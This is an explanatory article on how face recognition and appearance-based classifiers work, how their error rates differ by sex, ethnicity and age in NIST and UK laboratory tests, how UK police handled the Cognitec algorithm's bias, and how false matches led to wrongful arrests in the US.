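# How AI systems classify people by their appearance, and the evidence of bias

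## How software reads a person's appearance

Classification by appearance is the use of software to draw conclusions about people from pictures of their faces, bodies or clothes. Phones use it to recognize their owners, police forces to identify people on camera, and websites to estimate whether visitors are old enough to enter. Some companies sell programs that they say can identify terrorists or people with high IQs from video of their faces. Most of this software now consists of neural networks, programs whose developers adjust huge numbers of internal values until the outputs fit a large collection of examples.

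People use these programs to identify the person in a picture or to assign that person to a group, such as an age band, a sex or a race. Some users also try to infer traits that a camera does not record, such as character, intelligence or politics.

The technical literature usually distinguishes only between identifying a person and everything else software reads from a face. NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, runs public tests of face software and has split them into one track for identifying people and one for measuring aspects of a face. *FATE* (Hanaoka, 2025) lists the questions behind the tests, including "same person or not?" and "how old?". *Attitudes Toward Facial Analysis AI* (Ullstein, Engelmann and colleagues, 2024) makes the same distinction and reports that developers have tried to infer traits ranging from age to beauty and intelligence.

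Software that estimates age from a face is programmed in much the same way as software that estimates intelligence, but the evidence for checking such judgments differs. An age estimate can be checked against a birth certificate, but there is no comparable record of whether someone is trustworthy. Laypeople seem to notice the difference. Ullstein and colleagues surveyed 4,468 people in Argentina, Japan, Kenya and the US, who tended to agree that software should not infer intelligence or trustworthiness from a portrait, but accepted that it could in principle detect glasses.

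### From photograph to answer

Suppose a shop keeps photographs of known shoplifters, and its camera records a woman walking in. Engineers call the new picture the probe and the stored pictures the reference database. *Frankenstein in the Pipeline* (da Hora, 2026) traces how little of such a picture remains after each processing step. The full frame holds about 2 million pixel values.

A detector first finds the face and draws a box around it, and the software discards everything outside the box. If the detector misses the face, perhaps because the person is looking down, no later step can recover it. *CipherFace* (2025), a design for matching faces in encrypted form, cites research in which detection accounts for up to 42% of a system's overall performance and the next step, alignment, for another 6%.

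In alignment, the software locates a few landmarks, commonly the eyes, the tip of the nose and the corners of the mouth. It then turns and scales the face until those points sit in standard positions. *Template-based Multi-Domain Face Recognition* (2024) explains that this is meant to keep a tilted head or a more distant camera from changing the result. The aligned image is typically 112 by 112 pixels.

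A neural network converts this square into an embedding, a list of numbers built so that similar faces get similar lists. A common length is 512 numbers. Nobody assigns them meanings such as "width of nose"; they come out of training. In one well-known method, developers feed the network photographs in threes, two of the same person (a and p) and one of somebody else (n), and adjust it until as many triples as possible satisfy

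distance(a, p) + margin < distance(a, n)

where the margin is a fixed number that keeps different people well apart. ArcFace, a newer method in wide use, enforces a similar gap but measures it as an angle.

To compare two faces, the software computes how nearly their embeddings point in the same direction. *City Sentinel* (2026), a surveillance system, uses the standard formula, cosine similarity:

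S = (x · y) / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

Here x is the embedding of the probe and y is the embedding of a stored face. The top line multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products, and the bottom line divides out their lengths. S equals 1 when the lists point the same way and is near 0 when they have little in common. Because S measures a degree of resemblance, somebody has to choose a threshold, the score above which the system reports a match.

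Developers choose very different similarity thresholds. *City Sentinel* reports a match above 0.35. *A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Real-Time Intelligent Video Surveillance* (2026), a system for controlling access to workplaces, requires a similarity above 0.4 and a distance below 1.0. For embeddings of length 1, the distance rule is stricter, because it amounts to a similarity above 0.5. *Drishti AI-Event Guardian* (2026), which looks for missing people in crowds, requires 0.72. Scores from different networks are not strictly comparable, but a score of 0.6 would count as a match in the first two systems and not in the third.

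The *Drishti* developers chose a threshold of 0.72 after a trial on 200 pairs of photographs. At that threshold, 93% of the reported matches were correct, and the system found 81% of the true matches. A lower threshold would have found more missing people but raised more false alarms. Two hundred pairs is a small trial for software that can search 50,000 stored faces at a time.

da Hora objects to the whole procedure, and not only to its errors. On this view, a system that treats closeness between two lists as identity has already thrown away the context by which people know one another, and better accuracy cannot repair that. da Hora concludes that institutions should abandon such systems altogether. A reader can reject that conclusion and still accept a narrower technical point: the software produces a similarity score, and "this is her" is an interpretation that people add.

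### How a classifier learns its categories

Software that infers a person's group or character starts with the same detection and alignment, but then runs a classifier instead of comparing faces. One program can do both. In the workplace system, a single pass over a face returns the box, the landmarks, the embedding and estimates of age and gender. If no stored face is close enough, the system labels the person "Unknown" and reports their age, gender and emotion, which it does not report for people it identifies.

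A simple classifier multiplies each number in the embedding by a weight, adds up the results and squeezes the total into a score between 0 and 1:

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · x + b))

where x is the embedding, w the list of weights and b a constant. The weights start out arbitrary. Developers then run through thousands of labelled pictures, and wherever the score is far from the label, the training procedure shifts the weights slightly to shrink the gap. Afterwards they test the classifier on pictures that they held back. A threshold again turns the score into a category.

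A classifier learns about a category only from the labels, so where they come from matters a good deal. Some come from official documents. For a 2019 test, NIST used 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people from the State Department, the Department of Homeland Security and the FBI, whose records gave each person's age, sex and either race or country of birth. Other labels come from the people in the pictures, such as dating site members who state their sexual orientation.

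Very often, though, observers supply the label by looking at the picture. Ullstein and colleagues describe a process in which somebody picks the categories, defines the ground truth (the answer that counts as correct) and gives labellers guidelines. The gender categories are usually just female and male. Developers train vision-language models on images together with text, so the words people happened to put next to photographs on the web become another source of labels.

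These sources can disagree about the same person. A passport may record a sex that its holder does not identify with, and a stranger looking at the photograph may guess either way. The meaning of a test result therefore depends on which source supplied the labels. If observers supplied them, "95% accurate" means that the software agrees with the observers 95% of the time, and the observers may be wrong about the person.

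Even with good labels, training favours any feature that predicts the label, including proxies, which predict it only because the two happen to occur together in the data. McGill Office for Science and Society's *When AI Looks Into Your Face, It Spits Out Dangerous Nonsense* discusses a study, since retracted for lack of ethics approval, that claimed to detect criminality in faces. The photographs of criminals and non-criminals came from different settings, so the network could have sorted them by lighting, framing or background.

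Undark's *Facing Facts* reported a similar flaw in an earlier study, which compared identification photographs of convicts with pictures of other people from web searches. Two critics, Carl Bergstrom and Jevin West, suggested that the software had picked up small differences in facial expression. In a study of sexual orientation, the researchers' composite face for gay men wore glasses. Michal Kosinski, one of the researchers, thought this might be a matter of fashion, which is plausible but would not be a difference in facial structure.

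Proxies are hard to catch in ordinary testing. If the test pictures come from the same two sources as the training pictures, the lighting will predict the label there too, and the classifier will score well until someone uses it on pictures from elsewhere. A better test is to change something irrelevant and see whether the result changes. The McGill writer did this with a personality app, which first returned a bear and a "choleric-melancholic" temperament. When the writer smiled, in the same clothes and the same light, the app returned a horse and a sanguine-phlegmatic temperament.

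### Counting the errors

Suppose a shop's software flags customers who look under 18, and the shop later learns everyone's true age. The counts in this table are invented.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Customers under 18 | 100 | 100 |
| Flagged correctly | 90 | 80 |
| Missed (false negatives) | 10 | 20 |
| Adult customers | 900 | 900 |
| Flagged wrongly (false positives) | 45 | 90 |
| Passed correctly | 855 | 810 |

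A false positive is an adult the software flags, and a false negative is a minor it misses. In group A the false positive rate is 45 out of 900, or 5%, and in group B it is 10%. A gap like this between groups is called a demographic differential. Here the software makes both kinds of error more often in group B, but a system can also wrongly flag more people in one group and miss more in another.

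In face matching, a false positive is a match between photographs of two different people, and a false negative is a failure to match two photographs of the same person. In 2019, NIST tested 189 algorithms and found that most were more accurate for some demographic groups than for others. How much an error matters depends on the use. Patrick Grother, who led the study, pointed out that a false negative on a phone usually means the owner has to try again, while a false positive in a database search puts the wrong person on a list of candidates for further scrutiny. For such searches, testers separately report the false positive identification rate, the share of searches for someone not in the database that still return a candidate.

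How far the shopkeeper can trust a flag depends on both the software's error rates and the base rate, meaning how common the trait is among the people scanned. In group A, one customer in ten is a minor, and 90 of the 135 flags, or two thirds, are correct. Suppose the same software, with the same error rates, is used in a wine shop where only one customer in a hundred is a minor. Among 10,000 customers, it will correctly flag 90 minors and wrongly flag 495 adults, so about 15% of its flags will be correct. Plain accuracy is an even worse guide in the wine shop, because a program that never flags anyone would be right 99% of the time.

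Researchers often report the AUC ("area under the curve"), a measure that doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the chance that the classifier gives a higher score to a random person with the trait than to a random person without it. For example, if a classifier meant to detect minors gives three minors scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 and two adults scores of 0.6 and 0.2, the minor scores higher in five of the six possible minor-adult pairs, so the AUC is 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The AUC is useful for comparing classifiers, but it doesn't reflect how rare the trait is, because every pair contains exactly one person who has it. When the trait is rare, a classifier with a high AUC can still be wrong about most of the people it flags.

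### Judging character by the face

Physiognomy, the belief that a person's face shows their character, goes back to ancient Mesopotamia. The Swiss theologian Johann Lavater made it widely popular in the late 1700s. In the 19th century, the Italian criminologist Cesare Lombroso taught that criminals were evolutionary throwbacks, recognisable by a sloping forehead or an asymmetrical face. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics" in 1883, made composite photographs by overlaying many portraits. Da Hora regards these as forerunners of embeddings, because both methods reduce particular people to a standard form that is then treated as the truth. The parallel is loose, since a composite blends people together while an embedding should keep them apart, but the link between physiognomy and eugenics is clear. Most scientists abandoned Lombroso's ideas after the Second World War.

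Psychologists had begun testing such claims well before that. *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* (Kramer, Mileva and Ritchie, 2018) describes a 1920s study by Cleeton and Knight, who wanted to stop businesses from recruiting by head shape. They had friends and casual observers rate members of student societies for qualities such as leadership and intelligence. The two groups' ratings agreed closely, but they were unrelated to head width, forehead breadth or the distance between the eyes.

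Later work has shown that people form such impressions quickly. Willis and Todorov (2006), in *First impressions*, showed people unfamiliar faces for a tenth of a second and asked them to judge one trait, such as trustworthiness, competence or aggressiveness. Their judgements correlated highly with those of people who could look for as long as they liked.

How much people appear to agree about a face depends on the statistic used. Kramer and colleagues had students rate 200 photographs twice. When students judged how masculine or feminine unfamiliar faces looked, any two students' ratings correlated at 0.79 on average, close to the 0.87 correlation between a student's own first and second ratings. For dominance, the correlations were 0.37 between students and 0.62 between a student's own ratings. Many studies report higher agreement because they use Cronbach's alpha, a statistic that rises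 with the number of raters. If 80 people's ratings correlated with one another at only 0.10, alpha would still be 0.90.

Lavan and Sutherland (2024), in *Idiosyncratic and shared contributions shape impressions from voices and faces*, found much the same division. Observers mostly shared impressions of age and gender, but impressions of traits like trustworthiness depended about as much on the individual observer as on what observers had in common. *Why is the literature on first impressions so focused on White faces?* adds that studies have probably overstated agreement because most of the faces and raters were White. Still, people agree well above chance on who looks trustworthy.

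People judge trustworthiness from faces with little accuracy. *Accuracy in Facial Trustworthiness Impressions* (Foo, Sutherland and colleagues, 2022) pooled the available studies and found a correlation of 0.14 between how trustworthy people look and how trustworthy they are. Appearance therefore accounts for about 2% of the differences in trustworthiness between people, and Foo and colleagues judged this accuracy "unlikely to be of practical utility".

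Earlier experiments may have overstated how well people can judge trustworthiness from faces. Jaeger, Oud and colleagues (2022), in *Can people detect the trustworthiness of strangers based on their facial appearance?*, noted that many had reused one set of photographs, and that some had deliberately picked the faces that people had judged most accurately before. They ran two new experiments with real money. In the first, 131 students saw photographs of 31 strangers and decided whether to send each one 10 Swiss francs. The experimenters tripled whatever a student sent, and the stranger had already decided how much to return. Students' choices were unrelated to which strangers paid them back. In the second, 266 students earned money for predicting the strangers' behaviour, and did no better.

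*Understanding trait impressions from faces* (Sutherland and Young, 2022) reports that impressions of a person's traits can differ as much between photographs of one person as between different people, because expression, camera angle and lighting all affect them. *Understanding the role of cultural learning in the emergence of first impressions* (Over and Cook, 2026) argues that people learn many of their associations between faces and traits from films, storybooks and propaganda, which would explain how a community can share an impression that has little basis in fact.

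Software can learn these impressions too. Sutherland and Young describe a neural network that used 65 measured facial features to predict more than half of the variance in people's impressions of photographs outside its training set. A developer who uses strangers' ratings as labels can therefore build a "trustworthiness" classifier that does well in every test against further ratings, even if the ratings are unrelated to whether people repay loans.

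## Matching a face to an identity

Identity is easier to check than trustworthiness because two photographs either show the same person or they don't. Testers can get many pairs with known answers from passports, arrest records and volunteers.

Software matches faces in two ways. In one-to-one matching, someone claims an identity and the software compares a new picture of them, called the probe, with one stored picture, as a phone does when its owner unlocks it. In one-to-many matching, nobody claims an identity, and the software compares the probe with every face in a reference database and ranks them by similarity. Police use this to identify people in security camera footage.

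Both methods rely on the similarity scores and thresholds described above. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, a guide to its current tests, warns against reading the score as a probability, so a score of 0.9 does not mean a 90% chance that two pictures show the same person. Some developers use a scale from 0 to 1, and others use 300 to 10,000.

A one-to-many search produces a list of candidates, which the operator can limit in two ways. Police investigators have traditionally asked for a fixed number of faces, say the 50 most similar, whatever their scores. If the wanted person is not in the database, the software still returns 50 faces, all of them wrong, so the false positive identification rate is 100%. The operator can instead set a threshold, and the software then returns only faces that score above it, often none. An automatic boarding gate needs a threshold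 because nobody is there to look through a list.

### Why large databases produce more false matches

Suppose that the software wrongly matches two different people with probability FMR, the false match rate. It then correctly rejects any one stranger with probability 1 − FMR. A search for someone who is not in the database avoids a false candidate only if the software rejects all N stored faces. If the comparisons are independent, the chance of that is 1 − FMR multiplied by itself N times. The chance of at least one false candidate is therefore

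FPIR = 1 − (1 − FMR)^N

When N × FMR is much smaller than 1, the result is close to N × FMR, so a database ten times as large produces about ten times as many false alarms. The table shows the result for 180,000 faces, the size of the database in a British test described below, and for 19 million, roughly the number of photographs British police can search.

| False match rate | Searches with a false candidate, 180,000 faces | Searches with a false candidate, 19 million faces |
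|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | 16% | almost 100% |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.2% | 17% |
| 1 in 10 billion | 0.002% | 0.2% |

An error rate that sounds negligible for unlocking a phone can thus make a national search useless unless the operator raises the threshold.

The number of false alarms also depends on how many searches the system runs. NIST gives the example of a casino that keeps photographs of 500 known cheats and uses software with a false match rate of one in a million. Only one search in 2,000 will produce a false alarm, but if 10,000 people visit each day, staff will have to handle about five.

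The formula is exact only if every comparison has the same chance of a false match and the results are independent. Real databases meet neither condition. False matches are more common between people of the same sex, ethnicity and age. In NIST's tests, which use groups from widely separated regions, a search is perhaps 10 to 100 times more likely to return a stranger from the probe's own group than one from another group. Databases also hold several photographs of some people, and a probe that resembles one photograph of a stranger will probably resemble the others.

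Some programs work differently. Some adjust each score based on the other scores in the same search. Others index the stored faces to find the most similar ones quickly, without comparing the probe with every face. For some of these programs, the rate of false candidates stays roughly flat as the database grows, so the formula is wrong for them.

For programs that do compare the probe with every face, a better approximation splits the database into groups:

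FPIR for group i ≈ n₁ × FMR(i,1) + n₂ × FMR(i,2) + …

Here n₁ is the number of stored faces from group 1, and FMR(i,1) is the rate at which people from group i falsely match people from group 1. In a hypothetical example from NIST, a database contains 80,000 men and 20,000 women. Two different women falsely match once in 100,000 comparisons, two different men once in 10 million, and a man and a woman never. A search for a woman who is not in the database then produces a false candidate about 20% of the time (20,000 ÷ 100,000), compared with 0.8% for a man (80,000 ÷ 10 million). The rate is about 25 times as high for women, even though the database contains fewer of them.

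### NIST's measurements

*Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019), the NIST study mentioned earlier, reported that false positive rates often varied between groups by factors of 10 to more than 100. Rates of missed matches usually varied by a factor of less than 3.

With good photographs from applications for immigration benefits, false positives were most common among people born in East Asia and in West and East Africa, and least common among Eastern Europeans. But a number of algorithms developed in China had low false positive rates for East Asian faces. With US police photographs, American Indians had the highest rates. Women had more false positives than men across algorithms and sets of photographs, though this gap was smaller than the one between ethnic groups. Rates were also higher for children and the elderly than for middle-aged adults.

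Grother and colleagues criticised a common test in which academic researchers adjust the threshold for each group until all groups have the same false positive rate, and then compare how many matches the software misses. Almost all real systems apply one threshold to everybody, so the differences in false positive rates that the test removes reappear in use.

These results are now seven years old, and developers have submitted many algorithms since. For its current one-to-many test, NIST searches for adults from four regions in a database of about 728,000 border-crossing photographs. It sets each algorithm's threshold so that one in 500 searches for an Eastern European woman who isn't in the database returns a false candidate, then measures the error rates for the other groups at the same threshold.

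In the December 2025 version of the guide, the differences between groups vary widely by algorithm. One algorithm's false positive rate was about 200 times as high for East Asian women as for Eastern European women, and about 19 times as high for West African women. With another algorithm, no group's rate was more than three times that of Eastern European women.

One-to-one tests also show large gaps. One commercial algorithm falsely matched pairs of different Polish men aged 20 to 35 in about 1 in 16,000 comparisons, compared with about 1 in 200 for Kenyan women aged 20 or under and 1 in 72 for Nigerian women over 65. If phones used such an algorithm, two elderly Nigerian women would be much more likely than two young Polish men to be able to unlock each other's phones.

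NIST generally judges leading algorithms to be very accurate, but finds that they still tend to make more errors for some groups than for others, with some exceptions. It adds that some developers have worked on these gaps since 2019. Buyers of face recognition software therefore need results for the particular product, as an industry average is of little help.

### The algorithm behind the UK Police National Database

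British police run about 25,000 face searches a month on the Police National Database, which holds some 19 million photographs taken of people in custody. The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, commissioned the National Physical Laboratory, the country's measurement institute, to test the search algorithm, which comes from the company Cognitec. The laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) gives the results.

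The laboratory used photographs of 401 volunteers that London's Metropolitan Police had collected in 2022. Some volunteers came from agencies for actors and extras, and others were police cadets under 18. They stated their own gender and ethnicity. The reference database contained about 180,000 real custody photographs, with roughly 30,000 each of Asian, Black and white women and men. "Asian" covers Indian, Pakistani, Bangladeshi and other Asian backgrounds, so the figures cannot be compared directly with NIST's for East Asians.

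The testers ran 3,513 searches for volunteers whose picture was in the database and 3,914 for volunteers whose picture they had left out. Without a threshold, the right person came first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. The table shows the results at different thresholds. The second column covers searches for people in the database, and the others cover searches for people who were not.

| Threshold | Right person found | False candidate, everyone | False candidate, white women | False candidate, Black women |
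|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.1% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 3.2% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 14.9% | 71.6% |

At a threshold of 0.9, searches returned no false candidates. At 0.8, they returned a false candidate for 0.04% of white, 4.0% of Asian and 5.5% of Black subjects. Among Black subjects, the rate was 9.9% for women and 0.4% for men. The rate also varied with age, at 5.2% for people in their twenties and 0.1% for those aged 42 and over.

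The direction of these differences is well established, but their exact size is uncertain. The test included only 60 Black women, and the margin of error puts their false positive rate between about 5% and 15%. The standard error for white subjects is as large as their rate, which suggests that the rate is based on one false match or very few. Newspapers have reported that the system produces false positives for Black women almost 100 times as often as for white women. That ratio is correct for this sample at this threshold, but another sample could easily give 40 or 200. At a threshold of 0.7, where there are many more errors to count, the ratio is about 5.

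These figures also show that an average can be very misleading. If nearly all false candidates come from the probe's own group, dividing each group's rate by its 30,000 stored faces gives the false match rate within the group. At the 0.8 threshold, that rate is about 1 in 300,000 for two Black women and very roughly 1 in 30 million for two white women. The average for the whole test, about 1 in 7 million, is far from both.

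A threshold of 0.9 removed the false candidates, but the software then missed some groups more often than others. It found the right person in 97.9% of searches for Asian subjects, 91.3% for white subjects and 86.9% for Black subjects. It missed Black men most often, finding 83.0% of them compared with 90.1% of Black women, although this difference between the sexes fell just short of statistical significance. Black women had been the group most exposed to false matches at 0.8.

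A missed match usually does no harm to the person the police are looking for, but a false match can harm someone in the database who resembles that person and may become a suspect. Most false candidates belong to the same demographic group as the person in the police's picture, so each group's risk depends on whose pictures the police search with as well as on the software.

The National Physical Laboratory calculated each group's share of false top candidates at a threshold of 0.7. If police searched for equal numbers of people from all six demographic groups, Black women would make up 37% of the false top candidates and white men 4%. If the searches instead followed the pattern of arrests in England and Wales, Black women would make up 9% and white men 29%. The laboratory concluded that the choice of probe images can affect fairness more than the algorithm does.

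That is true of the totals, but the same figures still show the algorithm's effect. White men account for about 69% of the arrests in the laboratory's data but 29% of the false candidates, while Asian men account for about 7% of the arrests and 27% of the false candidates. All these calculations use the laboratory's balanced database. The real database has a different mix of people, which would change the shares again.

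### The threshold that police raised and lowered again

UK police knew about bias in their facial recognition system a year before the public did, according to internal documents described in Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. In 2022, Home Office tests found more false positives for women than for men. In September 2024, police chiefs learned from the laboratory's review that the system was more likely to suggest wrong matches for women, Black people and anyone aged 40 or under.

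The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the UK's forces, responded by ordering a higher threshold. This greatly reduced the bias, according to the documents, but it also cut the share of searches that returned a possible match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that "a once effective tactic, returned results of limited benefit", and the council reversed its decision the following month.

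Both sides have a reasonable case. The police treat a match as a lead, which a trained operator and then an investigating officer must check before anyone acts on it. As of November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches. A higher threshold will sometimes exclude the only lead that would have identified a violent offender. But Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Metropolitan Police's use of face recognition, called convenience "a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights" and pointed out that checking wrong matches also takes police time.

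The dispute depends largely on how many of the lost candidates were the right person. The two percentages don't show this, because a search can return someone other than the person on camera. On the laboratory's photographs, raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 removed every false candidate and lost about 7% of the correct ones. But those photographs were mostly sharp and well framed. A blurred still from a security camera probably scores lower even against the right person, so the police would have lost more true matches than the test suggests. They could settle much of the dispute by taking old searches whose outcomes they now know and rerunning them at both thresholds.

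The Home Office and the chiefs' council refused to tell the reporters which threshold the police now use. The government's *Summary* (2025) of the laboratory's test says that when a person is in the database, the algorithm finds them more than 99% of the time at the police's setting. In the laboratory's results, that rate corresponds to a threshold of about 0.8 or lower. The *Summary* also says the bias arises "in a limited set of circumstances". If the threshold is 0.8 or lower, those circumstances include ordinary searches for young Black women.

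The deputy commissioner of the regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, said in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that the office had heard of the bias only the week before, despite regular contact with the Home Office and the police. Police inspectors were still reporting bias in the algorithm in November 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026). That same month, the Home Office promised new legal safeguards and an independent watchdog in *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026).

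### The replacement algorithm

The Home Office has bought a different algorithm, from the company Idemia, and planned to begin operational tests in early 2026. The National Physical Laboratory tested this algorithm on the same volunteers with nearly the same database. Its *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) reports that the algorithm ranked the right person first in all 3,513 searches.

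True matches scored between 3,981 and 18,922 on Idemia's scale, and no stranger scored above 3,051. With any threshold between 3,052 and 3,981, the software therefore made no errors on these photographs, so its error rates could not differ between groups.

Differences do appear when the threshold is outside that range. At a threshold of 2,010, 5% of searches for people who are not in the database return a false candidate. The false candidate rate was 9.1% for Black women and 3.2% for white women. The laboratory did not find this ethnic difference statistically significant, but it did find a significant difference between age groups. At a very strict threshold of 7,727, the software found 97.4% of Asian, 95.2% of white and 92.5% of Black subjects.

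Even when operators set the threshold badly, the new algorithm's error rates differ less between groups than the old one's. With the old algorithm at a threshold of 0.75, 13.1% of all searches for people not in the database returned a false candidate, and the rate for Black women was 24 times that for white men. With the new algorithm at a threshold of 1,860, the overall rate was 10.0%, and the rate for Black women was twice that for Black men, the group with the lowest rate.

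A perfect score on 401 people does not guarantee a perfect system. The police database is about 100 times the size of the test database, so each search gives the software about 100 times as many chances to find a similar-looking stranger. If the true rate of false candidates in the test had been 0.05%, the testers could easily have seen none. By the formula above, that rate would rise to about 5% on 19 million photographs, which could narrow or close the gap between 3,051 and 3,981.

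Photographs in real use will also be worse. The laboratory notes that operators may need to adjust the threshold to the quality of their images. Stored pictures can be poor too. According to Biometric Update's *Poor quality images hold Scottish police facial recognition matches to 2%*, a Scottish review found that a "sizeable portion" of custody images taken between 2019 and 2024 were unusable for face recognition.

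### Why false matches are unequal

Face recognition software may wrongly match strangers from some groups more often because its training photographs included too few people from those groups. NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, an overview of its tests, supports this as one possible cause. A network trained on few people from a group gets little practice at telling them apart, so it gives pairs of strangers from that group higher similarity scores than pairs from other groups. More of these pairs then pass the threshold, which is the same for everyone.

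The best evidence in NIST's work that training data contributes to these differences is a group of Chinese algorithms with low false positive rates for East Asians. Their developers presumably trained them on more East Asian faces, but NIST compared finished products and did not retrain any on a different mix of faces. Training data is a less obvious explanation for the gap between women and men, which Grother and colleagues found consistently across algorithms.

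Another explanation is that people within some groups look more alike. NIST says false positives occur mainly because two faces are anatomically similar, and that they occur even with flawless photographs. Identical twins are the extreme case. The 401 British volunteers included one pair, and the old algorithm scored pictures of the two twins as high as it typically scored two pictures of one person.

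Resemblance explains why software confuses a woman with another woman more often than with a man, but it explains much less well why Black women have more false matches than white women. How similar two faces are depends on what the software measures, as the British tests show. At the 0.8 threshold, the old algorithm returned a false candidate for 9.9% of Black women. The new one, searching for the same women among nearly the same stored faces, returned no false candidates and still found everyone who was in the database. The photographs therefore contained enough information to tell these women apart, but the old algorithm did not use it.

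Poor photography, by contrast, mainly causes the software to miss true matches. A camera that underexposes dark skin loses detail, and one fixed at the wrong height photographs very tall or short people at an angle. In NIST's 2019 study, white and African American faces had the lowest miss rates in police photographs taken under standardised conditions. In hastier photographs from border crossings, the software generally missed people born in Africa and the Caribbean more often than others. This difference suggests that the camera is a large part of the cause.

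Some critics object that NIST's photographs are too good to show how face recognition fails in the street. NIST accepts that it lacks some kinds of bad picture, but replies that large differences in false positives between groups appear even with good ones. Worse pictures could widen or narrow those differences, depending on the algorithm, and researchers have not fully worked out the effect.

False matches within a group also become more likely when the database holds more faces from that group. NIST's current database holds about 94,000 East Asian women and 28,000 Eastern European women. That difference alone would make false candidates about 3.4 times as common for East Asian women. For the algorithm with a 200-fold gap between those groups, this leaves a gap of about 60-fold unexplained. The database in the British test held about equal numbers from each group, which removed this cause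 almost entirely, but a large gap remained.

Companies that sell face recognition respond that the leading algorithms now show very small differences. This is right for some products. As early as 2019, Grother and colleagues found that some developers had submitted highly accurate search algorithms with no detectable differences in false positives, and the Idemia results are a more recent example. But as a claim about leading algorithms in general, it conflicts with NIST's conclusion that most still distribute errors unevenly. Better algorithms also don't help people whom the police search for with an older product. British forces adopted their current version in 2021, two years after NIST showed that better ones existed.

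An organisation that has to use an algorithm with different error rates for different groups can still limit the harm. NIST advises setting a single threshold that keeps false positives acceptably low for the group with the highest rate. This keeps them acceptably low for everyone, but the system misses more matches. The British police chiefs did something close to this in September 2024, before deciding a month later that too many matches were being missed. An organisation could in principle use a different threshold for each group, but most systems cannot change the threshold according to who is in the picture.

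## When people act on a wrong match

Police forces generally tell officers to treat a face match as a lead, which means people have to catch any mistake before an arrest. In the known wrongful arrests, several people had a chance to catch the mistake but failed to.

A typical American case starts with a still from a security camera. A detective sends it to an analyst, often at another agency, who searches a database of mugshots or driving licences and sends back one or more candidates. The detective compares the pictures and may show a witness a line-up of photographs. If the witness picks the candidate, the detective asks a judge for a warrant, and officers make the arrest.

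If the offender is not in the database, every candidate is innocent. An analyst who carefully chooses the best match will choose the innocent person who looks most like the offender. The detective and the witness will both see a strong resemblance because the software selected for it.

### How the errors got through

In 2018, a thief took several watches from a Shinola store in Detroit. Police sent a blurry still from the store's video to the Michigan State Police, whose search returned the photograph from Robert Williams's expired driving licence. Detroit police put the photograph in a line-up and showed it to a contractor who worked on loss prevention for the store. The contractor picked Williams, but had not been there on the day and knew the thief only from the same poor video, so the choice added no new information.

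A detective then applied for a warrant without telling the magistrate about these weaknesses. In January 2020, officers arrested Williams in front of his wife and two daughters and held him for 30 hours. The American Civil Liberties Union, which represented him, describes this as the first publicly reported wrongful arrest from a face match in its case summary, *Williams v. City of Detroit*.

Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff in February 2023 for a robbery and carjacking. According to her lawsuit, a facial recognition search matched a woman in petrol station footage to a mugshot of Woodruff that was about eight years old, and the robbery victim then picked her photograph from a line-up. Woodruff was eight months pregnant, and the woman in the footage was not visibly pregnant. Prosecutors dropped the charges a month later. Metro Times, a Detroit newspaper, notes that the city had by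 then adopted a policy under which a match was only a tip and could not be the sole basis for an arrest. Because the police also had the line-up identification, they could believe that they had followed the policy.

Robert Dillon's case reached court in June 2026. Police in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, were looking for a man who had tried to lure a child at a McDonald's. An employee of the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office ran grainy pictures of the man through a shared state facial recognition system, which returned Dillon as a match with a similarity score of 93%, according to Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man*. A detective may read such a score as near certainty, but it is not the probability that the match is correct.

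A restaurant employee then picked Dillon out of a photo line-up. The ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (2026) names the investigator who swore the affidavit for the warrant. According to the ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v. City of Jacksonville Beach*, the application left out that the suspect was a regular at the restaurant, while Dillon lived five hours away and had told police he had never been to the town. It also left out that a search of number plate cameras had found no trace of his car near the restaurant. Police arrested him in August 2024, and prosecutors cleared him after he sent them text messages from an ordinary day at work.

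The Florida system uses algorithms from Idemia, whose product made no errors in the British laboratory test described above, though the versions may differ. Even a good algorithm is little protection if police give it a grainy picture and treat the closest match as the culprit.

Information about a search can also be lost as it passes between people. In *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance*, Yu and Wessler of the ACLU describe how a bank investigator emailed a picture of the suspect in a series of Maryland frauds to a national list of police and private investigators. Someone on the list ran a face search and named Kimberlee Williams, a grandmother in Oklahoma, in reply. The bank told police in one county that the name came from facial recognition software, but not who had run the search or how. It told police in two other counties only that the suspect had been "recognized".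 Detectives compared the photographs themselves, thought they looked similar and obtained warrants. Williams, who had never been to Maryland, spent six months in jail in 2021.

More recent arrests are similar. In April 2025, New York police arrested Trevis Williams, who was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the suspect. In July 2025, US Marshals in Tennessee arrested Angela Lipps on a warrant from Fargo, North Dakota, for bank thefts there. According to ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026), she spent six months in detention and is suing for $10 million. Yu and Wessler report that police in her case, as in Dillon's, apparently never checked whether the suspect could have been in the state where the crime took place.

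### Why a line-up is weak confirmation

A line-up is useful when police suspect someone for reasons unrelated to appearance, such as a fingerprint. If that suspect is innocent, they are no more likely to resemble the offender than anyone else in the line-up, and a witness who guesses among six photographs will pick them about one time in six. But an innocent person found through a face search will usually look much more like the offender than the others do.

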